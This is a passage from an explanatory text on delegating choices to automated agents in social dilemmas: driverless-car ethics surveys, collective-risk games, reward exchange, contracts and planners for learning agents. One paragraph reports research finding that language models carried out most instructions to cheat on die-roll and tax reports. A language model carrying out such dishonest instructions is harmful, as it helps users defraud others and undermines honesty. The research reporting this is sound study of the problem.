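| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to consider buying a driverless car? | 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

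The purchase figures and points are medians. The fourth survey fits the dilemma best, because people judged the same car in three ways and gave it fewer points only when they were buying it themselves.

A law requiring every driverless car to minimise deaths would leave only the top left cell of the risk table, but people could avoid it by continuing to drive themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents. They cite an estimate that driverless cars could prevent up to 90% of traffic accidents. Suppose human driving kills 100 of the million people each year, and driverless cars would reduce this to 10 with the protective setting or 1 with the minimising one. The law would then save 9 lives a year, but if it delayed the switch to driverless cars by one year, 90 more people would die, and the law would take ten years to make up for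 those deaths.

Nobody in these surveys bought a car, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the drop from 59 to 21 reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns that such surveys may not reflect real situations. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the data as showing a slight preference for the minimising car among people who imagined riding alone, and adds that most trips are solo because cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average. This objection weakens the third survey's result, but the fourth survey found a gap for a car with a single passenger. Many buyers also need the same car for all their trips, including those with their children.

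The surveys are also limited because they described deaths as certain, whereas a real car would have to act on probabilities. The experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* therefore varied how likely the driver and the pedestrians were to be injured. Someone who rejects a car that would certainly kill them might accept one that puts them at small risk to save ten people.

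### Why programming ahead raised cooperation

Most settings concern less dramatic choices. In the experiments in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), people decided whether a car should run its air conditioning, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played ten rounds in groups of four. Half decided each time the car stopped, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, however selfish or generous they said they were.

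*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports that Gratch had expected programming a machine to make people more selfish, because earlier work suggested that acting through human representatives does. The researchers think it made people less selfish because the immediate selfish reward is less prominent when they are programming, so they think more about the common good. Someone filling in a car's settings at home, for example, only imagines the discomfort that a driver sitting in a hot car feels.

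Another possible explanation is commitment, since someone who cannot change the program cannot give in to temptation later. But the effect persisted when one experiment let people reprogram their cars along the way, so commitment cannot be the whole explanation. Carne also reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that people adjusted their programs to how others had behaved, and that the effect appeared in an abstract game with no cars. Together, the five experiments had 1,225 participants.

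Handing over decisions can also weaken cooperation. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), online drivers steered small robotic cars by remote control. Safety systems that acted for the drivers eroded the reciprocity that people otherwise developed. One possible reason for the difference is that de Melo's participants had to think about the other people when they wrote their programs, while Shirado's could leave coordination to the car.

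### A shared target and a shared risk

In a *collective-risk dilemma*, members of a group risk losing their remaining money unless their combined contributions reach a target. Researchers use it to study problems such as climate action, where people pay now to avoid a later loss. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), each member of a group of six started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. Everyone kept what they had left if the total reached 120; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

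If all six pay 2 every round, they reach exactly 120 and keep 20 each. If one person pays nothing and the other five still pay 20 each, the group fails, and that person can expect only 10% of 40, or 4. But if the others make up the shortfall, that person keeps all 40. If nobody else pays, paying is pointless, because one person's 40 units cannot reach the target. Each member therefore wants the group to reach the target, but with other members paying for it.

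Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared groups of people who played for themselves with groups whose members each made a single decision beforehand, by choosing or programming an agent to play for them. Another treatment mixed people with agents from successful groups in the programming treatment.

| Players | Number of groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents that their owners chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
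| Six agents that their owners programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

The list had five agents, identified only by letters. One always paid 0, one always paid 2 and one always paid 4. The fourth, the compensator, paid only if the other five players in its group had together paid 10 or less in the previous round. The fifth, the reciprocal agent, paid only if they had paid 10 or more. People who programmed their own agent set its first payment, a threshold, and what it should pay when the others' total was above, equal to or below that threshold.

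People who chose an agent from a list and people who programmed their own had similar success rates but used different agents. Compared with a model of how people play, those who chose from the list favoured the reciprocal agent and the one that always paid 4. Of those who programmed, 31% made an agent that always paid 2, 41% made one that compensated when others paid too little, only 10% made a reciprocal agent, and 8% made one that never paid. Most people in both treatments said they would rather play for themselves next time, but those who had programmed were more willing to delegate again.

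It is uncertain whether delegation improved the success rate. Even with the two delegation treatments combined, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people playing for themselves, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The groups without agents also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs varied more in all the treatments with agents than among people playing for themselves.

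People also misjudged the agents' contributions. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### Why good intentions can miss the target

An agent can be generous and still fail because nobody corrects it during the game. Suppose six owners each program a compensator that pays 2 in the first round. In each later round, it pays 4 if the others paid less than 10 in total in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. In the first round, each agent sees the others pay 10, so in the second round all six pay nothing. From then on, they alternate between all paying 4 and all paying nothing. After ten rounds, each has paid 18, for a total of 108, which is 12 short of the target, though any owner watching the final round would gladly have paid more.

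Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, found a similar weakness in a larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50% chance of losing the money its members had kept. Each member's expected result was therefore 20 whether everyone paid 20 or nobody paid.

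When members could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 in each round, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them but were not significantly more likely to reach the target. When members could also contribute 1 or 3, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, compared with about half of those with agents. Agents' owners often aimed at the right total, but the totals varied widely between groups. In one treatment, the average total was 79.85, almost exactly on target, but some groups still fell short.

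Each group then played an unexpected second game, for which owners could reprogram their agents. Among groups that used agents, members of those that had failed raised their contributions much more than members of those that had succeeded. Among groups without agents, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that owners may see a selfish-looking agent as a mistake rather than a betrayal, or that programming puts them in a calmer state of mind.

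They attribute the different result in 2022 partly to the larger groups and the higher risk. Together, the two experiments are better evidence that delegation makes people willing to contribute than that it makes groups succeed. An agent that checked the remaining gap in the last few rounds, or let its owner check it, might combine that willingness with the precision of people who play for themselves.

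### When delegation makes cheating easier

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging effect in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it. The figures below come from two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, that gave nearly identical results.

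| How people reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A person who cheats by writing rules has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", while a person using the dial only has to ask for more profit and can leave the false reports to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial therefore makes people feel less bad about being dishonest.

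The percentages make this comparison look more precise than it is. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would be honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants were. One of the three sets of training examples was honest, so random choice there would be honest a third of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones.

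In another experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about 25% reported asking for some cheating. They asked for it about as often from a machine as from another person. Across this experiment and one on tax evasion, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply. The language models obeyed about 60% to 95%. These models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now several generations old. The most effective way to reduce cheating was to end the user's message with a specific prohibition, such as a ban on misreporting die rolls. A general reminder about fairness had much less effect on most models.

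The interface explains part of the conflict with the earlier studies. In the collective-risk experiments, owners chose or set specific behaviour, which resembles writing rules more than turning a dial. But even the rule-writers cheated more than people who reported for themselves, so something else must matter too, possibly who bears the loss. A false die roll took nothing from another participant, whereas a selfish agent in the collective-risk dilemma endangered its own owner's money. In the tax experiment, where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people who instructed machines asked them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those who instructed human agents.

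### Choosing an agent with different aims

Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent based on its past reports, and the participants preferred dishonest agents. An owner can also gain from an agent's character without cheating, if that character changes what a competitor does. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers analysed it in 1985 in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*. In a standard example, an owner hires a manager who cares about sales as well as profit.

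Suppose Ana and Ben sell identical honey at the same market, and their agents decide how much to bring. The price per kilo is $12 minus $1 for every kilo on sale, and the honey costs nothing to produce. If each agent maximises its own owner's profit, each brings 4 kilos, the price is $4 and each owner earns $16.

Now Ana tells her agent to act as if every kilo sold were worth an extra $3, and Ben's agent knows this. Her agent brings 6 kilos. Ben's agent does best by bringing only 3, since more would push the price down too far. The price falls to $3, and Ana earns $18 while Ben earns $9. Because her agent doesn't share her aims, Ana earns more than she would with an agent that scored perfectly on a measure of how well it matches its principal.

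Ben has the same opportunity. If both owners give their agents the extra $3, each agent brings 5 kilos, the price falls to $2 and each owner earns only $10.

| | Ben's agent: profit | Ben's agent: profit plus $3 per kilo |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent: profit** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Ana's agent: profit plus $3 per kilo** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

The choice of agents is therefore a prisoner's dilemma that leaves both owners worse off, although buyers get more honey at a lower price. If the agents set prices instead of quantities, the effect can reverse, because an agent visibly set to favour high prices encourages its competitor to charge more too.

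The strategy works only if the competitor knows the agent's aims and believes they won't change. If Ben's agent didn't know about the extra $3, it would still bring 4 kilos. Ana's agent would bring 5.5, the price would be $2.50 and she would earn $13.75, less than with an agent that simply maximised profit.

### What designers can set

Designers influence this earlier game by setting defaults, even when owners make the final choice. Defaults matter most for owners who never open the settings menu. In the six-person collective-risk dilemma, a default payment of 2 per round would reach the target exactly if nobody changed it, but the group would fail if a single owner switched to 0. A safer default would also cover part of any shortfall in the final rounds. Köbis and colleagues suggest having people do tasks themselves by default, since 74% of their participants said they would prefer that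 in future. This would reduce dishonest delegation, but people who kept the default would lose the effort savings of delegating.

The interface determines how clearly owners have to express what they want. Köbis and colleagues advise against designs that let owners easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. A car's menu could describe a setting as protecting the passenger even if ten pedestrians die, rather than as "maximum safety". Clear wording also makes it easier to hold owners to account. Bonnefon and colleagues ask, without answering, whether a buyer who knowingly chose one version of a car's moral rules would share the blame for the harm it caused.

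Designers can also decide how much owners learn about each other's settings. According to USC Viterbi's *What might sheep and driverless cars have in common* (2021), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch suggested that campaigns could tell people when their peers had set their cars to protect others, because people tend to follow social norms. This could backfire if most peers had chosen to protect themselves.

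Visibility also makes selfish commitments possible. If one owner in the six-person game visibly locks an agent to pay nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying 24 each. That leaves them 16 each, more than the 4 they can expect if they give up, while the first owner keeps 40. If two owners do this, the other four have to pay 30 each and keep 10, still more than 4. If three do it, the other three would have to pay everything they have, so they give up and everyone can expect 4. In the experiments, owners chose their agents without seeing the others' choices, so they could not exploit each other this way.

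In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who did not know whether they faced a person or a language model got about the same payoffs as people who knew they faced a person (0.71 and 0.69 on the study's index). Hiding the use of an agent did no measurable harm in that study, but it would leave people unable to check a promise about how an agent will behave.

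Mandatory rules remove the selfish setting. In the collective-risk dilemma, a minimum payment of 2 per round guarantees success and leaves everyone with 20. This works because nobody can leave the game, whereas car buyers can refuse a regulated car, so a regulator has to consider how many would refuse as well as how the cars would behave. De Melo points out that responsibility for the settings may also be divided among governments, manufacturers and owners. A rule for one of these groups leaves the others free to pursue their own interests.

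## Payments and contracts in shared-resource problems

A mandatory setting ends a dilemma by removing the selfish choice, while payments leave people free to make that choice but reduce what they gain from it. The size of the payments needed depends especially on how many people share the resource.

In the street of homes on one electricity grid, running the heating at the evening peak is worth 2 to a household and adds 5 to charges that the homes split equally. If the street had only two homes, a household that did this would pay 2.5 of the added charge and lose 0.5 overall, so it would have no reason to do it. With three homes it would gain 0.33, and with 100 it gains 1.95. If every household runs its heating at the peak, each loses 3 regardless of the number of homes, but in a larger group each household bears less of the harm it causes.

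Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found a similar pattern among learning agents in Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents pick it bare. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the orchard productive, but groups of five to seven quickly stripped it.

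### Giving away part of the reward

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a remedy they call *reward exchange*. Before the game starts, each of n agents commits to keeping a share s of its earnings and dividing the rest equally among the others. The agents share losses in the same way. The agreement gives each agent a stake in the others' success while leaving it free to choose its own actions. Their example is a village where everyone who cuts wood in the common forest owes part of it to the neighbours.

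If agents keep all of their own rewards, the dilemma is unchanged. If each of the n agents keeps only 1/n and splits the rest equally among the others, they all receive the same amount, so each does best by making the total as large as possible. Willis and colleagues look for the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the dominant choice. The higher this share, the easier the dilemma is to solve.

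In Ana and Ben's heat pump problem, the possible payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each keeps a share s of their payoff and gives 1 − s to the other. The table shows Ana's payoff after the exchange.

| Ben's agent requests | Ana's agent: moderate | Ana's agent: full | Moderate is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 5s | s ≤ 3/5 |
| Full | 5(1 − s) | s + (1 − s) = 1 | s ≤ 4/5 |

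Both conditions have to hold, so each person can keep at most 3/5 of their own payoff. At 3/5, Ana gets 3 from either choice when Ben's agent requests moderate heat. If she keeps slightly less, moderate heat is strictly better for her. When both agents cooperate, each person gives away 1.2 and receives 1.2, so neither loses anything from the agreement. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, and the limit rises to 3/4.

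The same method works for a *public goods game*, in which n players each have 1 unit of money and can pay it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the money by r, which is more than 1 but less than n, and splits the result equally. A player who pays in 1 gets back r/n, a loss of 1 − r/n, while each of the other n − 1 players gains r/n. Under reward exchange, the contributor bears only a share s of its own loss and receives a share (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other player's gain. The total effect on the contributor is

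s × (r/n − 1) + (n − 1) × (1 − s)/(n − 1) × r/n = r/n − s

Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if s is below r/n. If the fund doubles the money (r = 2), each player must keep less than 1/2 of what they earn in a group of four, and less than 1/10 in a group of 20.

The formula also applies to the street. A household that waits until after the peak gives up 2 and saves the street 5, so r is 2.5. With 100 households, each could keep only 2.5% of its payoff.

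The limit also depends on the return on the next contribution. In the 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues consider a fund whose returns fall once contributions reach a certain amount. Suppose there are ten players, and the first half-unit each contributes triples in value while anything beyond that grows by only 50%. Players who keep between 15% and 30% contribute only the first half-unit, and they contribute everything only if they keep less than 15%.

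These calculations assume that agents share every cost and benefit, but in practice they can share only what a meter or a bank account records. A household that gave away 97.5% of the money it saved by insulating its loft, and still did all the work itself, would probably not insulate it. Reward exchange is therefore much more realistic for two flats than for a whole street.

### When some neighbours matter more than others

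Equal sharing wastes money if people are affected mainly by a few neighbours, so Willis and colleagues also let each agent choose how much to give each of the others. They record the shares in a *transfer matrix*, a table with a row for each giver and a column for each recipient, where every row adds up to 1. They then look for the matrix that maximises the share kept by the agent that keeps the least.

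In one example, n players sit in a ring. A player that defects gets a reward of 1, while one that cooperates gives a reward of 3 to the next player. If each player keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among all the others, a cooperator gets back (1 − s)/(n − 1) of that 3. With three players, this makes cooperation worthwhile only if s is at most 3/5. If each player instead gives only to the one whose cooperation helps it, the cooperator gets back 3(1 − s), and everyone can keep up to 3/4. This limit doesn't fall as the ring grows, because each player still has to reward only one other.

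The table shows how much each of 20 players can keep when they play the same kind of game in different arrangements.

| Who affects whom | Equal sharing | Best choice of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Each player helps one neighbour | 14% | 75% |
| Everyone helps everyone, but half as much with each step of distance | 14% | about 43% |
| Everyone helps everyone equally | 14% | 14% |
| One central player deals with each of the others | 14% | 14% |

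In the second arrangement, players need to reward only their two closest neighbours, because people further away have their own neighbours to reward them. In the last, the central player has to reward 19 people, so choosing recipients carefully doesn't help. A large group is therefore hard to organise mainly when its members all affect each other about equally or all depend on the same person. An electricity grid is close to the third arrangement, while noise between flats is closer to the second.

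Finding the best matrix is a standard optimisation problem, but the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of players, because cooperation has to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. In one game, the solver took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17. Just listing the payoffs for 30 players would require about 30 billion numbers.

The method can also produce results that some players consider unfair. Suppose Ana's payoffs are three times as large as Ben's, so that they get 9 and 3 if they both cooperate and 3 and 1 if they both defect. Each can keep half of their own payoff. Ana has to give Ben only 1/18 of her payoff to make him cooperate, but she can't keep the remaining 4/9, because then she would gain by defecting. If Ben gets it, both end up with 6. Ana is still better off than without an agreement, but she can object that she created most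 of the value. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a neutral "lawyer", who pays it out only to players who cooperated. In this example, the lawyer could leave Ana with 8 and Ben with 4.

### Estimating the share from learned behaviour

Nobody can write down a payoff table for an orchard in which agents move around for 2,000 steps, so in 2025 experiments Willis and colleagues estimated the limit by training agents. They first let the agents learn to be selfish, then lowered the share each agent kept, in small steps, as training continued. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below its highest level.

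They did this for Commons Harvest and for Clean Up, in which apples grow only if somebody removes pollution from a river. Each game had seven agents, and the table shows total rewards averaged over five training runs.

| Share each agent kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated limit is between 29% and 33% in Commons Harvest and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. Both are about twice the 14% that each agent would keep if all seven split everything equally. The upper figure for Clean Up depends on the significance threshold, because the difference between 25% and 29% had a p-value of 0.06, which is significant at the paper's threshold of 0.1 but not at the more common 0.05.

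Agents that had not first learned to be selfish also cooperated when they kept slightly more than these limits, although they took longer to learn to cooperate. In Clean Up, reward exchange led one agent to clean full-time and pick no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

Sharing rewards did not solve every problem. One agent alone in the orchard collected more than seven agents that shared their rewards, because the seven had trouble coordinating. In a third environment, agents could eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Agents that learned there from scratch ate almost only red ones, and sharing rewards did not help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so green mushrooms were the better choice even for a selfish agent. The agents' failure to discover this looked like a social dilemma. An operator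 who sees agents ruin a shared resource should therefore check whether they would gain by behaving better before paying them to do it.

### Contracts about actions

Reward exchange applies to everything an agent earns, while a contract can attach a payment only to the harmful action. In the street example, a home that runs at the peak could be charged just over 1.95, split among the other 99 homes. This removes the reason to run at the peak, and nobody pays if everyone waits.

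Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add such contracts to games between learning agents. The process has three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which sets who pays whom in each situation, depending on what the agents do. It can also include a payment on signing. The payments always add up to zero, so no money enters or leaves the group.
2. The other agents accept or reject the proposal. If any of them rejects it, they play the original game.
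3. If they all accept, the payments apply automatically for the rest of the game. The agents can still take any action, so they can't break the contract, but some actions now cost them money.

Christoffersen and colleagues show that agents must be able to commit in advance. Earlier researchers had let agents give each other gifts during the game, but these gifts cannot change the game's equilibria, because a selfish agent has no reason to pay for help it has already received.

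Their main theorem is about *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. This excludes empty threats, such as threatening never to clean the river under a contract that would make cleaning worthwhile. The theorem states that every such equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff, under these conditions:

- All agents can see the complete state of the game.
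- The same agent always makes the proposals.
- Contracts can depend on every state and every agent's action.
- Payments can be as large as R ÷ (1 − γ), where R is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is how much an agent values a reward one step later compared with a reward now.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, contracts must allow payments of up to 100. If a contract charges an agent this much for any departure from the best plan, the agent has nothing to gain by departing. If the next state always reveals who departed, the contract can depend on the current and next states alone, without recording actions.

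The proof also shows that the person whose agent proposes the contract gets the whole gain from it. Suppose Ana's agent makes the proposal in the heat pump game. Without a contract, Ana and Ben get 1 each, and with moderate heat they get 3 each. Her agent offers a contract with a heavy fine for full heat and a payment of 2 from Ben when he signs. Ben then ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, the same as if he refused, and Ana gets 3 + 2 = 5. Ben's agent gains nothing by accepting, but its refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium, because Ana's agent could then offer Ben a tiny amount more, which his agent would accept.

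In larger groups, too, the agent that proposes the contract gets the entire gain. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly unfair in some settings. A designer can prevent this by limiting the payments, but the limits may also rule out the best outcome. Letting agents take turns proposing doesn't reliably help, because the theorem can fail with several proposers. An agent may steer the game towards a situation in which it would do well without a contract, so that the next proposer has to offer it more.

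In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to agents that see only part of the situation. They show that a wider choice of contracts still leads to higher welfare, a weaker result than guaranteeing the best outcome.

### Teaching agents to use contracts

An agent can judge a contract only if it knows how everyone would behave under it. If agents learn to play and to negotiate at the same time, they may reject a good contract because they haven't yet learned how to benefit from it. Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), separates the two tasks. For the first nine-tenths of training, a program picks contracts at random and the agents learn to play under them. MOCA then holds this behaviour fixed while the agents spend the last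 tenth learning which contracts to propose and accept.

The researchers tested MOCA with two, four and eight agents in several games, including these three.

| Environment | Dilemma | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Slow cars block an ambulance where two lanes merge. Each moment of delay costs the ambulance 100 and a car 1. | The ambulance pays each car in proportion to how far behind it the car is when it merges. A car that is ahead pays the ambulance. |
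| Pollution | Apples grow only if agents remove waste from a river, which earns them nothing. | The other agents pay up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. |
| Common resource | Apples grow faster near other apples, but agents gain by picking them now. | An agent pays the others up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. |

Payments can make an agreement acceptable to agents that would otherwise lose by it. In the traffic example, the group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but the cars lose time by doing so and would refuse without compensation.

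Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with selfish agents, agents that could give gifts, agents that learned to play and negotiate at the same time, and a single controller that moved every agent to maximise the total reward. In all three environments, MOCA did at least as well as the single controller, and often much better, except in the common-resource environment with two agents. The grid there was so large that the two rarely got in each other's way, and selfish agents did best. Agents that learned to play and negotiate at the same time did well enough in traffic but fell short in the pollution game with four or eight agents.

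The agents with contracts beat the single controller because the number of joint actions the controller had to explore grew exponentially with the number of agents. In theory, a perfect controller would do at least as well as any group of separate agents. The result therefore shows that contracts made learning easier, but not how close the agents came to the best possible outcome.

The researchers also designed every contract by hand, which required them to know in advance which behaviour caused the problem. The agents chose only the size of the payment. In real disputes, people often disagree about what counts as harm. Language models can negotiate terms in words, so they need separate tests.

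### A planner that pays learning agents

If the agents can't agree on a contract, an outsider can reward or fine them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes a planning agent that watches two learning agents play, gives them extra rewards or punishments after each round, and tries to maximise the sum of their original payoffs.

Ordinary trial and error is a poor way for the planner to learn which payments to make, because a payment doesn't change the original payoffs in that round. It only changes what the agents learn from the round, and so how they behave later. The planner therefore predicts how each payment will change the agents' next learning step and prefers payments that move them towards higher welfare. To do this, it must either have access to the agents' internal settings or estimate them from the agents' behaviour.

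Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a Stag Hunt, with 4,000 rounds of each. The agents learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present, but did not reach mutual cooperation in any of the games without it.

At first, the planner rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it punished defection instead, because this had become cheaper (Baumann and colleagues also count fines as a cost). Suppose an agent needs an incentive of 2 to cooperate. If it cooperates in 10% of rounds, a reward of 2 for cooperating costs an average of 0.2 per round, while a fine of 2 for defecting costs an average of 1.8. If it cooperates in 90% of rounds, the reward costs 1.8 and the fine costs 0.2. As defection became rare, the payments fell towards zero.

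In some games, the agents kept cooperating after the researchers switched off the planner, but in others they cooperated only while it stayed on. This fits the theory, because two agents that already cooperate in a Stag Hunt have no reason to stop, while in a prisoner's dilemma each can gain by defecting as soon as the fines end.

The learners were very simple. Each had a single number that set how often it cooperated, and none tried to influence the planner. An agent that understood the planner's method could defect on purpose to make the planner offer rewards again. The planner also needs money for the rewards and authority to collect the fines. Baumann and colleagues therefore include a version in which the planner can only move rewards from one agent to the other. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent always gains 1 by defecting, so a fine of slightly more than 1, paid to the other agent,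 would in principle be enough to remove the incentive to defect.

### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) examines how much an outsider must pay to influence agents' choices when it can't change the rules, forbid any choices or collect money from the agents. The outsider can only promise them payments for certain outcomes, and they believe it. The promises have to make the desired choices dominant, and k is the most the outsider will have to pay when the agents make those choices.

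In one example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast server to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same server, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one.

| Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

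Both agents want to avoid choosing the same server, but neither knows what the other will do. An outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one.

| Payoffs with the promises | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast server and agent 2 does better on the slow one, whatever the other agent does, so they end up on different servers. The outsider pays nothing, because both promised payments were for outcomes that don't happen.

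Promises this large are risky if the agents can make side deals. If both chose the fast server, they would get 13 + 3 = 16 in total instead of 10, and could share the outsider's money. Promises of 2 and 5 would be safer. They also make the desired choices dominant, but the agents would get a total of only 8 or 9 if they chose the same server.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least an outsider must pay to bring about an outcome is the sum of what each agent could gain by departing from it alone. This is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. For the two self-driving cars, making them take different routes costs 1, since the car on the beachfront could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to the other car's route. For Ana and Ben, mutual cooperation costs 4, because each could gain 2 by defecting. The outsider would therefore pay as much as cooperation adds to their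 total payoff, which rises from 2 to 6.

Free promises can therefore help agents choose between equilibria, but they can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. They also don't have to favour the same agent every time. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an outsider with a suitable randomising device can, at no cost, bring about any equilibrium based on a shared random signal. For example, the two agents could toss a coin for the fast server and average 5 each.

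The price formula assumes that the outsider knows everyone's payoffs. If the payoffs are private, the outsider generally cannot implement the outcome it wants for free. For the same reason, the platform using Wu and colleagues' mechanism had to pay Frank more than the tagging ban cost him to get his agreement.

### How the cost grows with the group

The public goods game with r = 2 allows a direct comparison of sharing rewards, fining people and paying them from outside. The last column shows the group's total gain if everyone contributes.

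| Players | Most each can keep | Fine for withholding 1 unit | Outsider's total payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.80 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.90 | 18 | 20 |

The required fine is 1 − r/n, which never exceeds 1, because a player can't save more than the unit it withholds. No one pays it if everyone contributes. An outsider who can only reward people must pay every player that amount, and in a large group the total approaches the whole gain, so the share that players can keep falls towards zero. Fines therefore suit large groups best, provided someone can see who contributed and make the others pay.

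Agreement also becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If each principal independently has a 95% chance of signing, a contract that needs everyone's signature succeeds 81% of the time with four principals but only 36% of the time with 20. But dropping this requirement encourages free-riding. Suppose three of the four players have signed and will contribute. If the fourth signs too, everyone gets 2. If the fourth stays out and contributes nothing, it keeps its own unit and receives 1.5 from the fund, for a total of 2.5, while the other three get 1.5 each. Making the contract take effect only if all four sign removes this incentive, because refusing then leaves everyone with 1. However, it lets the last player to sign demand extra money.

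Even when only two parties are involved, one may not want to sign a contract. Willis and colleagues point out that an agent playing Chicken has no reason to share its rewards if it expects the other to give way. In their version of the game, that agent would get 4 without an agreement and 3 with one.

### Evidence, enforcement and authority

Contracts and reward exchange need different evidence. A contract about peak heating needs a meter that records when each home draws power, and many homes already have one. Reward exchange needs a record of what the agents gain, not what they do, and an agent that understates its gains keeps more of them. The gain from heating is comfort, which nobody can meter, so a contract is easier to check in this case. Sharing rewards may be easier in a business partnership, where profits appear in the accounts but effort is hard to see.

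In the experiments, a program changes the agents' rewards, so payment is certain. Real agents need another way to enforce payment. Willis and colleagues list reputation, legal contracts, smart contracts and programs that can inspect each other before they play. A court may be too slow and expensive for a charge of 1.95, but an electricity company could add it to the bill.

Payments also require everyone to value money roughly equally. Willis and colleagues assume a common currency that all players value equally. Without one, a fine that stops a poor household from heating at the peak may have no effect on a rich one. The street could then reach its target while the people who most need to save money go without heating. Maximising the sum of payoffs in dollars hides this problem. A contract that benefits everyone who signs it can also hurt outsiders, as when sellers agree not to undercut each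 other.

None of these models includes principals who have to approve the payments. The agents in them spend their own rewards, whereas Ben's heating agent would spend Ben's money. The agent in the theorem accepts any contract that leaves it no worse off, but Ben may not want to give Ana the entire gain. He could tell his agent to reject any contract that gives him less than half of it. If Ana has told hers to demand two-thirds, the agents will not agree on a contract, and Ana and Ben will again disagree about what is fair.

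Ben could also limit how much his agent may commit him to pay. This protects him from a bad contract, but a limit that is too low can stop a good contract from deterring defection. If he allows fines of no more than 1, full heat is still worth 5 − 1 = 4 to him when Ana's agent requests moderate heat, compared with 3 for cooperating. To deter defection, he has to authorise a fine of more than the 2 he could gain by defecting, and accept that he will owe it if his agent requests full heat by mistake.

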